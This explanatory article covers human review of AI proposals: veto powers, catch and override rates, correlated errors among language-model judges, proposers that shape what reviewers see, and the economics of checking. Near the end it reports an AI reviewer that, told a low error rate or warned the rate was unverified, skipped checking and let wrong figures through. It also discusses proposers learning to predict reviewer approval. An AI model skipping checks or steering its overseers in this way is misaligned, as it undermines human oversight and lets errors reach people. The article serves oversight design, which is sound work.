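# Human oversight designs in AI decision pipelines: veto, bottleneck and rubber-stamping

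## What a human approval step in an AI pipeline does

A human approval step is a point in an automated process where a person must accept an AI system's proposal before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist signs or rejects a finding that software drafted from a scan. A caseworker confirms or dismisses a fraud charge that a program raised against a benefit claimant. A programmer approves or refuses each command that a coding agent, an AI system that writes software by running commands and editing files, asks to run. Engineers and lawyers usually call this arrangement "human in the loop".

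The proposer is the AI system that makes a suggestion, and the reviewer is the person who can approve, change or block it. A reviewer who can block a proposal but not change or replace it has a veto. Organisations add reviewers because proposers make mistakes and, in some fields, because the law requires human oversight. The review step becomes a bottleneck when proposals arrive faster than reviewers can examine them properly. Reviewers are rubber-stamping when they approve proposals without enough scrutiny to detect bad ones.

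### One proposal from start to finish

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that uses AI to look for acute bleeding in CT scans of the head. The proposer is a tool that analyses the images, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. If the tool is well calibrated, its probabilities match how often bleeding is present, so nine in ten of the scans it scores at 90% show a bleed.

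Many pipelines put automated checkers between the proposer and the person. In this hospital, one checker might be a program that tests whether the scan is complete and belongs to the right patient, and another might be a second model that analyses the same images. Automated consensus means that several AI checkers return the same verdict on a case.

The radiologist then looks at the images, the highlighted regions and the patient's notes, and approves, blocks or changes the finding. The patient gets treatment or goes home. Later, a repeat scan, an operation or a decline in the patient's condition may show whether the finding was right.

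The approval step ends with a log entry. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, want every executed action to have a record of the evidence the system used, the uncertainty signals present at the time and the rule that authorised the action. Judging the review as well requires a record of the reviewer's decision, the time it took and the outcome once it is known. If the reviewer blocks, changes or replaces the AI's proposal, the decision is logged as an override. The hospital can later use these entries to score and retrain the AI, though logged decisions have biases of their own.

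### Approval, interruption and audit

The radiologist acts before anything happens to the patient. Some other reviewers can stop an action already under way, and others see only finished cases. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) counts all of this as oversight: intervening during execution, reversing faulty decisions and adjusting the system's parameters.

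When a person must approve each action in advance, a bad proposal does no harm unless someone approves it, but every good proposal has to wait too. When a person can only interrupt, the system acts without waiting, so a reviewer who looks away has in effect approved what it does. Interruption also takes time. Bainbridge (1983) noted in *Ironies of Automation* that manual shutdown works in industrial process control if the process can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. A failure that unfolds within seconds needs an automatic response.

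An audit can correct the decision it examines only if someone can still reverse it, but it can reveal patterns that no single case would show. In the hospital that Gaube and colleagues describe, a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the tool's accuracy over many scans, and a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients.

Some people move from approving each action to interrupting as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which then asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced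 users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, but people who have stopped approving each step can only intervene by interrupting, so the rate could rise even if they were paying less attention. Anthropic has since made an automatic mode the default on several plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, August 2026).

### Blocking, editing and deciding afresh

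*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) defines the limits of a veto precisely using the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer; here the source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" if the answer can change which output the program produces. The answer "stop", which halts the program with no output, does not count as such a change.

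If the program makes no real queries to the person, the person is doing what Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring. The program computes the same function whoever the person is, and the person decides only whether it finishes. If the program makes exactly one real query and returns the answer as its output, the person acts at the endpoint. If it can make an open-ended number of real queries, the interaction is involved. They illustrate the three cases with a route planner. One driver gets a single route to accept or reject. Another chooses between the fastest route and the most fuel-efficient. A third types "I want to visit my sibling", answers questions about dates and luggage, and may get advice to take the train.

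A pure veto is trivial monitoring in this sense. "Trivial" refers only to the computation, and stopping a machine can still be a crucial safety role. But the reviewer can only choose between the proposal and whatever happens when nobody approves anything. If the reviewer blocks a fraud charge, the claimant keeps the money. If the reviewer blocks a finding on a scan, the patient has no diagnosis, and somebody still has to make one. A radiologist who can edit the report can fix one that is mostly right, and a radiologist who can decide afresh can set it aside and write another.

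A veto becomes a slow way of choosing if the proposer responds to each block with a new attempt. The reviewer's answers then affect which output emerges, so by the definition above they are answers to real queries. Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved set-ups because a person who enters the process more often has more chances to spot trouble and apply their values. They concede that this makes the process harder to predict and explain.

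### What the override rate hides

For example, a reviewer might receive 1,000 proposals, 50 of them bad, and block 30 of the bad ones and 10 good ones. The catch rate, which is the share of bad proposals reaching the reviewer that the reviewer blocks or corrects, is then 30 out of 50, or 60%. Each blocked good proposal is a false veto. The 20 bad proposals that pass every check and take effect are escapes. The override rate, which is the share of reviewed proposals that the reviewer overrides, is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%.

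The table sets this example beside two other invented pipelines with the same override rate.

| | Basic example | Excellent proposer, careful reviewer | Poor proposer, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad proposals | 50 | 25 | 200 |
| Bad proposals caught | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| Escapes | 20 | 1 | 170 |
| False vetoes | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 96% | 15% |
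| Override rate | 4% | 4% | 4% |

With the poor proposer and the careless reviewer, nearly 18% of the proposals that take effect are bad. With the excellent proposer and the careful reviewer, the figure is about 0.1%. A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell these pipelines apart, and the algebra shows why. Write *b* for the share of proposals that are bad, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the share of good proposals that the reviewer wrongly blocks. Then

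override rate = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

which is one observed number and three unknowns. A reviewer who blocked every twenty-fifth proposal without opening any of them would also score 4%.

Kasneci and Kasneci write that if most outputs go through unchanged, the model may be strong or the review may be a formality. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, a rate consistent with both explanations. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

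Separating the possibilities requires finding bad proposals among the approved ones. One way is blind re-review, in which a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. Another is the seeded test case, in which the organisation places a proposal it knows is bad in the queue to measure how often reviewers catch such proposals. Bainbridge was wary of a related idea for plant operators, warning that they would stop trusting the system if designers artificially raised the rate of computer failures.

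Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the reviewer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to step in. A reviewer who steps in on weaker evidence will catch more bad proposals but also block more good ones. Better cues, or more skill in interpreting them, can help the reviewer catch more bad proposals while blocking fewer good ones.

### What the reviewer is there for

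Whether 20 escapes are too many depends on the reviewer's purpose, which rule-makers seldom state. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons for putting a person into an automated decision. The simplest is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and seize their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its findings were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a person had reviewed. The gap is weak evidence of what review achieved, because the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and even 44% is a very high error rate for a process that ended in charges.

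A reviewer may also apply values or local knowledge. For example, software may estimate the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is reasonable for most patients, but a doctor who knows that a patient is a practising Jehovah's Witness and opposed to transfusion has grounds to set the estimate aside, even though it is accurate for the population.

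An approval step can also make the reviewer responsible for the decision. Crootof and colleagues accept that this may be legitimate if the reviewer has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A reviewer without these is a "liability sponge", who takes blame that belongs to whoever designed or bought the system. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without any meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than people who had a choice. Requiring a powerless reviewer's approval may therefore not even make that person feel responsible.

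A human approval step also produces data, because each considered decision labels a case as good or bad. An organisation can use these labels to evaluate, calibrate and train the system that makes the proposals. Crootof and colleagues do not include producing data in their list of nine roles, but they call the list illustrative.

The powers a reviewer needs depend on the purpose of the approval step. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who explains decisions to the people affected needs insight into the system, but not the power to change its decisions. One who is there to absorb liability, a "liability sponge", only needs to be present. A reviewer who produces labels needs independent judgement more than power, and can do the job even if their verdicts change nothing. The purpose can also be delay. Regulators could require human approval of individual trades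 to slow high-frequency trading, and the bottleneck would then be intentional.

### Bainbridge's argument

When an approval step is meant to catch errors, the people doing it start at a disadvantage that Bainbridge described more than forty years ago. Designers see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator to do the tasks they could not automate and to monitor the machine. But laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the machine, but someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

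A more serious objection is that the operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because the computer works faster than the operator and takes more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, so it is unclear what standard the operator should apply. Bainbridge called this monitoring an "impossible task". The operator's skills also fade from disuse, while the unusual situations that require intervention demand more skill than average.

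This applies only partly to an approval step. The half-hour limit on watching a quiet dial does not transfer directly, because a review queue brings cases to the person one at a time and waits for an answer. The point about the log does apply, since a person can click "approve" as mindlessly as copy a number. The objection about knowledge is strongest where the machine outperforms the reviewer and both work from the same information. It is much weaker where checking an answer is easier than finding one, or where the reviewer knows something the machine was not given, such as a patient's religion.

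*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three domains, found that the ironies remained even though speed and reliability had improved. Greater reliability can even make them worse. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, is especially likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere.

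### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires four things of the overseer, and that together these are enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. A reviewer lacks it if the stop button is broken or if the organisation ignores their input by default; both offer only "pseudo-options". Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would do. Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep or a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders can take it away. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates has a conflict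 of interest if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. A reviewer with a few seconds for a case that needs ten minutes lacks epistemic access, and so is not responsible for the errors that get past review, even if the log names that reviewer and the organisation employs reviewers to take the blame.

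The conditions can be partly met, and a single measure can strengthen one while weakening another. Holding reviewers accountable for their decisions may make them pay closer attention. But if they must file a report only when they override a proposal, a reviewer who expects to have trouble explaining an override may approve a bad proposal.

In later work, Gaube and colleagues divide the knowledge requirement into whether the relevant cues are available, whether the reviewer notices them and whether they are interpreted correctly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on work-design research to suggest that motivating, satisfying work makes appropriate intentions more likely.

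How much power or knowledge is "sufficient" is deliberately left open, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts. An organisation still has to find out whether its reviewers have enough. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where reviewers lack the practical capacity for independent judgement. They propose tracking the mean review time per case, the detection rate for seeded errors, and the rates of override and escalation on safety-critical recommendations. Of these measures, only the detection rate for seeded errors directly estimates the catch rate, and only if the seeded errors resemble the real ones.

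## What a human veto adds when automated checkers already agree

A reviewer at the end of a pipeline often sees only the proposals that automated checkers have already passed. A bad proposal escapes if the checkers miss the fault and the reviewer misses it too, so

escape rate = *b* × *m* × (1 − *c*)

where *b* is the share of proposals that are bad, *m* is the share of bad proposals that the checkers pass, and *c* is the reviewer's catch rate on those. If 10% of proposals are bad, the checkers pass 20% of the bad ones and the reviewer catches 60% of what they passed, the escape rate is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.40, or 0.8%. Without the reviewer it would be 2%.

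### The catch rate that matters

The catch rate *c* should be measured on bad proposals that the automated checkers have already approved, because those are the ones in the reviewer's queue. An organisation could easily get *c* wrong by testing its reviewer on an ordinary mix of proposals and using the resulting catch rate of, say, 60%.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are bad and the checkers block 80 of them. A reviewer who judged all 1,000 alone would catch 60 of the bad ones. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the checkers', the reviewer catches 12 of the 20 that the checkers missed, and 8 escape. But the reviewer's 60 might include none of those 20, or all of them. A 60% catch rate on the ordinary mix is therefore compatible with the reviewer catching any share of the checkers' misses, from 0 to 100%. A low share seems more likely, since a subtle fault may be hard for both people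 and machines to spot. Seeded test cases give a useful estimate of this share only if the organisation picks bad proposals that its checkers have passed.

Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, make this calculation for a deployed financial analysis system in which AI agents can veto one another's work. Some agents plan the work, others write and run code, and "critics" can each send the result back. The critics run on models from different providers than the agents they check. Of 522 sessions, 130 had no problems. In the other 392, critics of code and charts dealt with the problem in 344 sessions. A critic of the final output dealt with 7 of the remaining 48, and users rejected the other 41. Multiplying the share of sessions with problems by the share left unresolved at each of the two critic stages gives 0.75 × 0.122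 × 0.854, or 7.8%. The observed share of rejected sessions was 7.9%.

This calculation does not require the layers to fail independently, although Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe it as assuming that they do. They measured the output critic's catch rate, 14.6%, on the 48 sessions that the earlier critics had let through, so the product must equal 41 out of 522, apart from rounding. Independence would matter for estimating, for example, how many faults the output critic would catch if it went first. The 75% counts sessions in which a critic intervened as well as those that users rejected, so it includes any good work that critics rejected by mistake. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues could not measure how often that happened.

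In 41 sessions, users rejected work that the automated critics had passed. In some, the agents had correctly carried out a request that the user had worded ambiguously. In others, the user disliked the style, or the analysis mishandled an unusual case such as the boundary of a fiscal year. The critics lacked the information to spot these problems, which is the best reason to expect a person to catch problems that automated checkers miss. The data do not show how many faulty analyses the users accepted.

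### What an extra veto costs

A human veto can also block good proposals. In the example above, suppose the checkers wrongly block 5% of the 900 good proposals and pass 855. A reviewer who wrongly vetoes 3% of those blocks about 26 good proposals and catches 12 bad ones. If the reviewer catches only 5 because they miss many of the same bad proposals as the checkers, they still block about 26 good ones. Better checkers worsen this ratio, because they leave fewer bad proposals to catch and about as many good ones to block.

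The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out this trade-off for organisations that screen projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares a hierarchy, where every screener must approve a project, with what they called a polyarchy, where one approval is enough and a project that one screener rejects can go to another. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) gives the formulas for two screeners. If each approves a given kind of project with probability *p*, a hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). The formulas apply to both good and bad projects, with a higher *p* for the good ones. A polyarchy therefore accepts more bad projects than a hierarchy but rejects fewer good ones.

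Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to a committee of *n* members that accepts a project if at least *k* of them approve. The probability of acceptance is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. Unanimity is *k* = *n*, and the any-one-approves rule is *k* = 1. The table applies the formula to three invented checkers, each of which passes 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, and to 1,000 proposals of which 50 are bad.

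| Rule | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed | False vetoes | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 90% | 20% | 95 | 10 |
| Any one of three approves | 99.9% | 48.8% | 1 | 24 |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 10.4% | 27 | 5 |
| All three approve | 72.9% | 0.8% | 257 | 0.4 |

A majority vote of three checkers produces fewer escapes and fewer false vetoes than a single checker. Requiring all three to approve prevents about 5 more escapes but adds about 231 false vetoes, so it is worthwhile only if an escape does more than about 48 times as much harm as a false veto. That may well be true of a wire transfer to a fraudster, but it is unlikely to be true of a badly worded email.

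Sah and Stiglitz proved that majority rule is best in the special case where screeners are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one and the average project in the pool is worth nothing. The best number of approvals to require rises as the pool gets worse. The best number of levels in a hierarchy falls as the pool improves or as evaluation costs more. A more accurate proposer improves the pool and therefore weakens the case for another veto, unless the damage from a single bad proposal getting through also grows.

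These results assume that screeners err independently and that the mix of projects does not depend on who will screen them. Both assumptions often fail in AI pipelines.

### Nine models, about two votes

The statistician Leslie Kish supplied a formula that shows how much correlation costs. A panel of *k* judges is worth

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. To compute it, write a 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each item the judge gets right, then correlate the lists of every pair of judges. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *k* independent votes divides the variance of one vote by *k*, but correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*. The formula gives the number of independent votes that would have the same variance. With *φ* = 0 the panel is worth all *k* votes, and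 with *φ* = 1 it is worth one. For any *φ* above zero the total stays below 1/*φ*, however many judges join.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes nine language models were worth. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. Individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

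The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error patterns who voted independently, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. Some items are harder than others, which would make even unrelated judges fail together, but shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. Accuracy on the other 681 items was only 63.1%, so answers were more likely to be right when the models agreed. But unanimous answers from independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 99.98% of the time.

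The usual remedies did little. Models from different companies were almost as correlated as models from the same company, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation and cut the panel to 1.94 effective votes. Across four datasets, established vote-weighting methods recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights. On three further datasets, two of language items and one in which judges chose the better of two responses, the panel provided 1.99 to 2.48 effective votes, and the best single model outperformed it each time.

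These were all choices from a short list of answers, and judges of open-ended work may correlate less or more. The models are also old. A test of newer ones points the same way, though it measures something slightly different. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities over permitted answers instead of writing text. They hoped that the two kinds of model would make different errors. On the graded criteria where Jev was most confidently wrong, three language models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, against 50.3% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies did so in 94.8%. The result for a second decision model was less extreme, at 86.5% against 47.9%.

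Some of this agreement may reflect doubtful answer keys. On the sets that several people had rated, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. Kohli's items have the same weakness. All nine models were wrong on 51 of them, and 36 of those were in the third of items that human annotators disagreed on most.

The value of one human veto over a panel of models depends on how the person's errors correlate with the panel's, which Kohli did not measure. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth about 5.8 effective votes on the main set of items, so people's errors overlap less than models' errors do, but this estimate doesn't cover the overlap between people and models. On the 51 items that every model got wrong, an average of 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's wrong answer, so a single reviewer would often have agreed with the models.

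### Before the vote, after consensus or only on disagreement

Suppose an organisation has a panel of AI checkers and one human reviewer, each with a veto. A proposal takes effect only if all of them pass it, so if their verdicts were fixed in advance, the order of review would not change which proposals get through. The order does change how many cases the reviewer has to read. It also changes what the reviewer knows when deciding, and people respond to seeing that several AIs agree.

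Kohli's figures allow a rough comparison if each majority verdict counts as a proposal. The panel gets 280 of 1,000 verdicts wrong. About 29 of these errors are among the 319 unanimous verdicts, and about 251 are among the 681 disputed ones.

| Where the person reviews | Cases to read | Panel errors among them | Errors the person never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the panel votes | 1,000 | 280 | 0 |
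| After consensus, on unanimous verdicts | 319 | 29 | 251 |
| Only on disagreement | 681 | 251 | 29 |

A person who reviews cases before the panel votes can catch any error and has no machine verdicts to rely on. The organisation also gets a human judgement on every case to compare with the panel's. But the person has to read all 1,000 cases, including 720 that the panel would have got right. Organisations usually put the expensive screener last because, as in Sah and Stiglitz's model, later levels in a hierarchy evaluate only what earlier levels have approved. How much reading this saves depends on how much the earlier levels block. If nearly every proposal is good and the checkers pass nearly all of them, a person at the end reads almost as many cases as a person at the start.

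Human review after consensus guards against errors that the machines share. The work is slow, with one error in every eleven cases, and the reviewer knows that nine models have already agreed. The organisation also has to decide how to handle disputed cases. Blocking them all would stop 251 wrong verdicts but discard about 430 correct ones, while letting the majority decide would allow the 251 errors to take effect without human review.

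Calling in a reviewer only when the checkers disagree makes better use of the reviewer's time, because 37% of disputed verdicts are wrong, about four times the rate among unanimous ones. But even a perfect reviewer would never see the 29 unanimous errors, which are about a tenth of the total. Their share of the remaining errors grows as review improves. If a reviewer corrected 60% of the disputed errors, about 100 of those would remain, and the unanimous errors would make up more than a fifth of what was left. If the worst harm comes from faults that no model can detect, reviewing only disagreements misses the cases that most need a person.

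Calling in a person only when automated checkers disagree works only if the checkers check the same thing. In the 522 sessions that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues studied, no checker ever approved something that another rejected, because one examined code, another charts and another the final output. Under that rule, a person would never have been called in. In their system, the user instead approves a plan and its acceptance criteria before any work starts, and sees the result after every checker has passed it. Approving the criteria early gives the user some influence over the standards the checkers later apply, which a veto at the end does not.

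### The power to write the proposals

So far we have treated bad proposals as mistakes and asked who notices them. But a reviewer who notices everything can still end up with poor results, because the proposer chooses which proposals to submit.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed this problem for local referendums on public spending. An "agenda setter", such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, the budget falls back to a level fixed by law. The setter wants the largest budget possible and knows what the voters prefer, so the setter proposes the largest budget that a majority will accept over the fallback.

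Suppose a single voter's ideal budget is $60 million, the fallback is $40 million, and the voter minds overspending and underspending equally. The voter will accept anything up to $80 million, which is as far above the ideal as the fallback is below it. If the fallback drops to $20 million, the voter will accept up to $100 million, so a worse fallback gives the proposer more power. If the fallback is at or above the voter's ideal, the voter will reject any larger budget.

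Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the bigger and more expensive a replacement voters will approve, even though the best size for the new bridge has little to do with the condition of the old one. They also warn that "zero-base budgeting", under which each programme gets no money unless legislators renew it, could strengthen the agencies it was meant to restrain.

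The same logic applies to a reviewer with a veto over an AI system. Suppose a website is down and a coding agent proposes a fix that rewrites half the program. The engineer on duty would prefer a ten-line change, but can only approve the rewrite or leave the site down, so they approve it. The engineer has made no error. If "bad" means worse than doing nothing, the catch rate is perfect and the log records a sensible approval, but the outcome is far from what the engineer would have chosen.

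The model only partly fits AI systems. It applies only when the proposer's aims differ from the reviewer's and the proposer can predict what the reviewer will accept. A system trained on past approvals could learn to predict this without anybody intending it. Whether its aims differ depends on what else the training rewarded, such as closing tickets quickly. Where the model does apply, it suggests two remedies. The organisation can improve the fallback, for example by keeping an older version of the site ready to restore, or it can let the reviewer edit the proposal or ask for a rival one, which ends the proposer's monopoly on proposals.

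Romer and Rosenthal considered a single vote, but many AI systems revise and resubmit. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes a series of proposals, each put to a vote against the winner of the last one. For a wide range of problems, the setter gets her favourite outcome if there are enough rounds, even when the voters foresee everything. In the paper's example, three voters choose among policies *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the setter likes *w* best and *z* least. The process starts at *z*, and different majorities accept moves to *y*, then *x*, then *w*, even though all three voters prefer *z* to *w*.

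A veto prevents this. If any one of the three voters could block every change, that voter could keep *z* and would never end up with something worse. When the proposer can keep revising, a veto therefore gives a person protection that a majority vote among checkers does not. The setter's power also depends on how many rounds are allowed. She does best with a moderate, fixed number, and in other models open-ended reconsideration severely limits her power.

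A fallible veto holder is more likely to let bad work through when it can be resubmitted. If a checker passes 20% of bad drafts and each new draft is an independent attempt, the chance that at least one of five bad drafts gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. This is the any-one-approves formula with attempts in place of screeners, so unlimited retries can make a strict check lenient. The risk is lower in practice because the proposer may fix the fault. In 109 of the sessions that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues recorded, the agents needed six or more extra rounds, but readers cannot tell from the log how often the work improved and how often a critic eventually missed the fault. They argue that retries correct false vetoes because good work that a critic wrongly rejects tends to pass in a later round, but retries also give bad work more chances to pass.

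## How much checking pays, and why reviewers stop checking

The calculations so far have treated the reviewer's catch rate as fixed, but it depends on how long the reviewer looks. A reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong has a reason to spend less time looking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out how much checking is worthwhile, using mathematics from search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy.

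### When to stop looking

Suppose an AI system drafts a one-page brief and a reviewer checks its figures against the sources. The model uses five quantities:

- *q* is the probability that the draft contains a fault (earlier formulas used *b*).
- *V* is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking.
- *κ* (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find a fault that is there.
- *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair a fault that the reviewer finds.
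- *c* is the number of minutes that an escaped fault costs later, which is more than *R*. (Earlier, *c* stood for the catch rate.)

The chance of finding a fault within *V* minutes, if there is one, is

catch rate = 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*)

This describes someone who searches steadily without knowing where the fault is. If *κ* is 5, they catch 63% of faults in the first five minutes and another 23% in the next five.

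Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute elsewhere. After *V* minutes, the expected saving from each further minute is *q* × (*c* − *R*)/*κ* × e^(−*V*/*κ*). The reviewer should stop when this falls to 1, which gives

best checking time = *κ* × ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*)

Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate *q* is above the threshold *q*†. At or below it, even the first minute of checking saves less than the time is worth, so the best checking time is zero.

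In Lijo's example, *κ* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 minutes and *c*, the time lost to an escape, is 600 minutes. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table shows the best policy for several error rates. Total time includes checking, repairs and escapes.

| Error rate *q* | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escape rate | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 min | 96% | 0.85% | 22.8 min |
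| 5% | 8.9 min | 83% | 0.85% | 14.4 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% | 5.9 min |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0 min |

The escape rate, the chance that a draft has a fault and the reviewer misses it, is *q* × e^(−*V*/*κ*). The reviewer decides in advance how long to check, and with the best checking time the escape rate is the smaller of *q* and *q*†. When *q* is above *q*†, a worse draft needs more checking to reach the same escape rate, *q*†.

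Cutting the proposer's error rate from 20% to 1% therefore saves 15 minutes of checking per draft, but just as many faults escape. Fewer faults escape only after *q* drops below the threshold and checking stops. Making drafts easier to check improves quality sooner. If each figure came with a link to its source and *κ* fell to 2.5 minutes, checking a draft with a 5% error rate would take 6.2 minutes instead of 8.9, and the escape rate would halve.

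Checking time also limits how much a faster proposer can help. In an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, experts took 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a finished attempt. Lijo calculates that if they review every output, the work cannot go more than about 3.7 times faster, even if the AI produces its drafts instantly.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that each draft has at most one important fault, repairs always work and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. The last assumption means that the model leaves out false vetoes. The logarithmic rule failed for some of the other search patterns Lijo tried, and in those cases the escape rate varied with *q*. In every version, a reviewer who underestimated the error rate never checked for longer, or let through fewer faults, than one who knew it.

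### The price of trusting too much

Suppose the proposer errs 10% of the time but the reviewer believes the rate is 1%. The reviewer checks for less than a minute instead of about 12, and finds fewer faults to repair. Each draft takes 12 minutes less, so the reviewer looks more productive to a manager who measures only review time. But the escape rate rises from 0.85% to 8.5%, which adds about 46 minutes of expected lost time later, so the organisation loses a net 33.5 minutes per draft.

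A reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m*, but still does some checking, loses the organisation *κ*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per draft. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes, and overestimating always wastes less time than underestimating by the same factor.

An organisation that wants to stop checking needs evidence that the error rate is below the threshold *q*†, which is 0.85% here. If the rate were exactly 0.85%, 352 randomly chosen drafts would have a 5% chance of all being free of faults. So 352 clean audits in a row support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below the threshold. In general, the organisation needs about 3/*q*† clean audits in a row. If an escape took up 6,000 minutes instead of 600, it would need about 3,600.

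The rule works only if the auditor would find every fault, so ordinary approvals do not count. A reviewer who spends one minute per draft catches only 18% of faults. For that reviewer, 352 approvals without a correction would rule out only error rates above about 4.7%. The audited drafts must also come from the same kind of task, and a new version of the proposer probably needs new audits.

### A test on an AI reviewer

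Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked briefs drafted by a smaller model. Each brief contained nine figures from company filings, and some had one planted error. The reviewer could look up one figure at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

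When Lijo gave the AI reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But the model predicts a gradual increase, and in 96% of reviews the reviewer looked up either none of the nine figures or all of them. The experiment could not confirm that escapes stay at *q*†, because checking all nine figures caught every planted error.

Lijo then told the AI reviewer that the error rate was 3% when it was really 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so wrong figures remained only where it hadn't looked up the relevant line. When Lijo warned it that the stated rate was unverified, in 26 of 40 reviews it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

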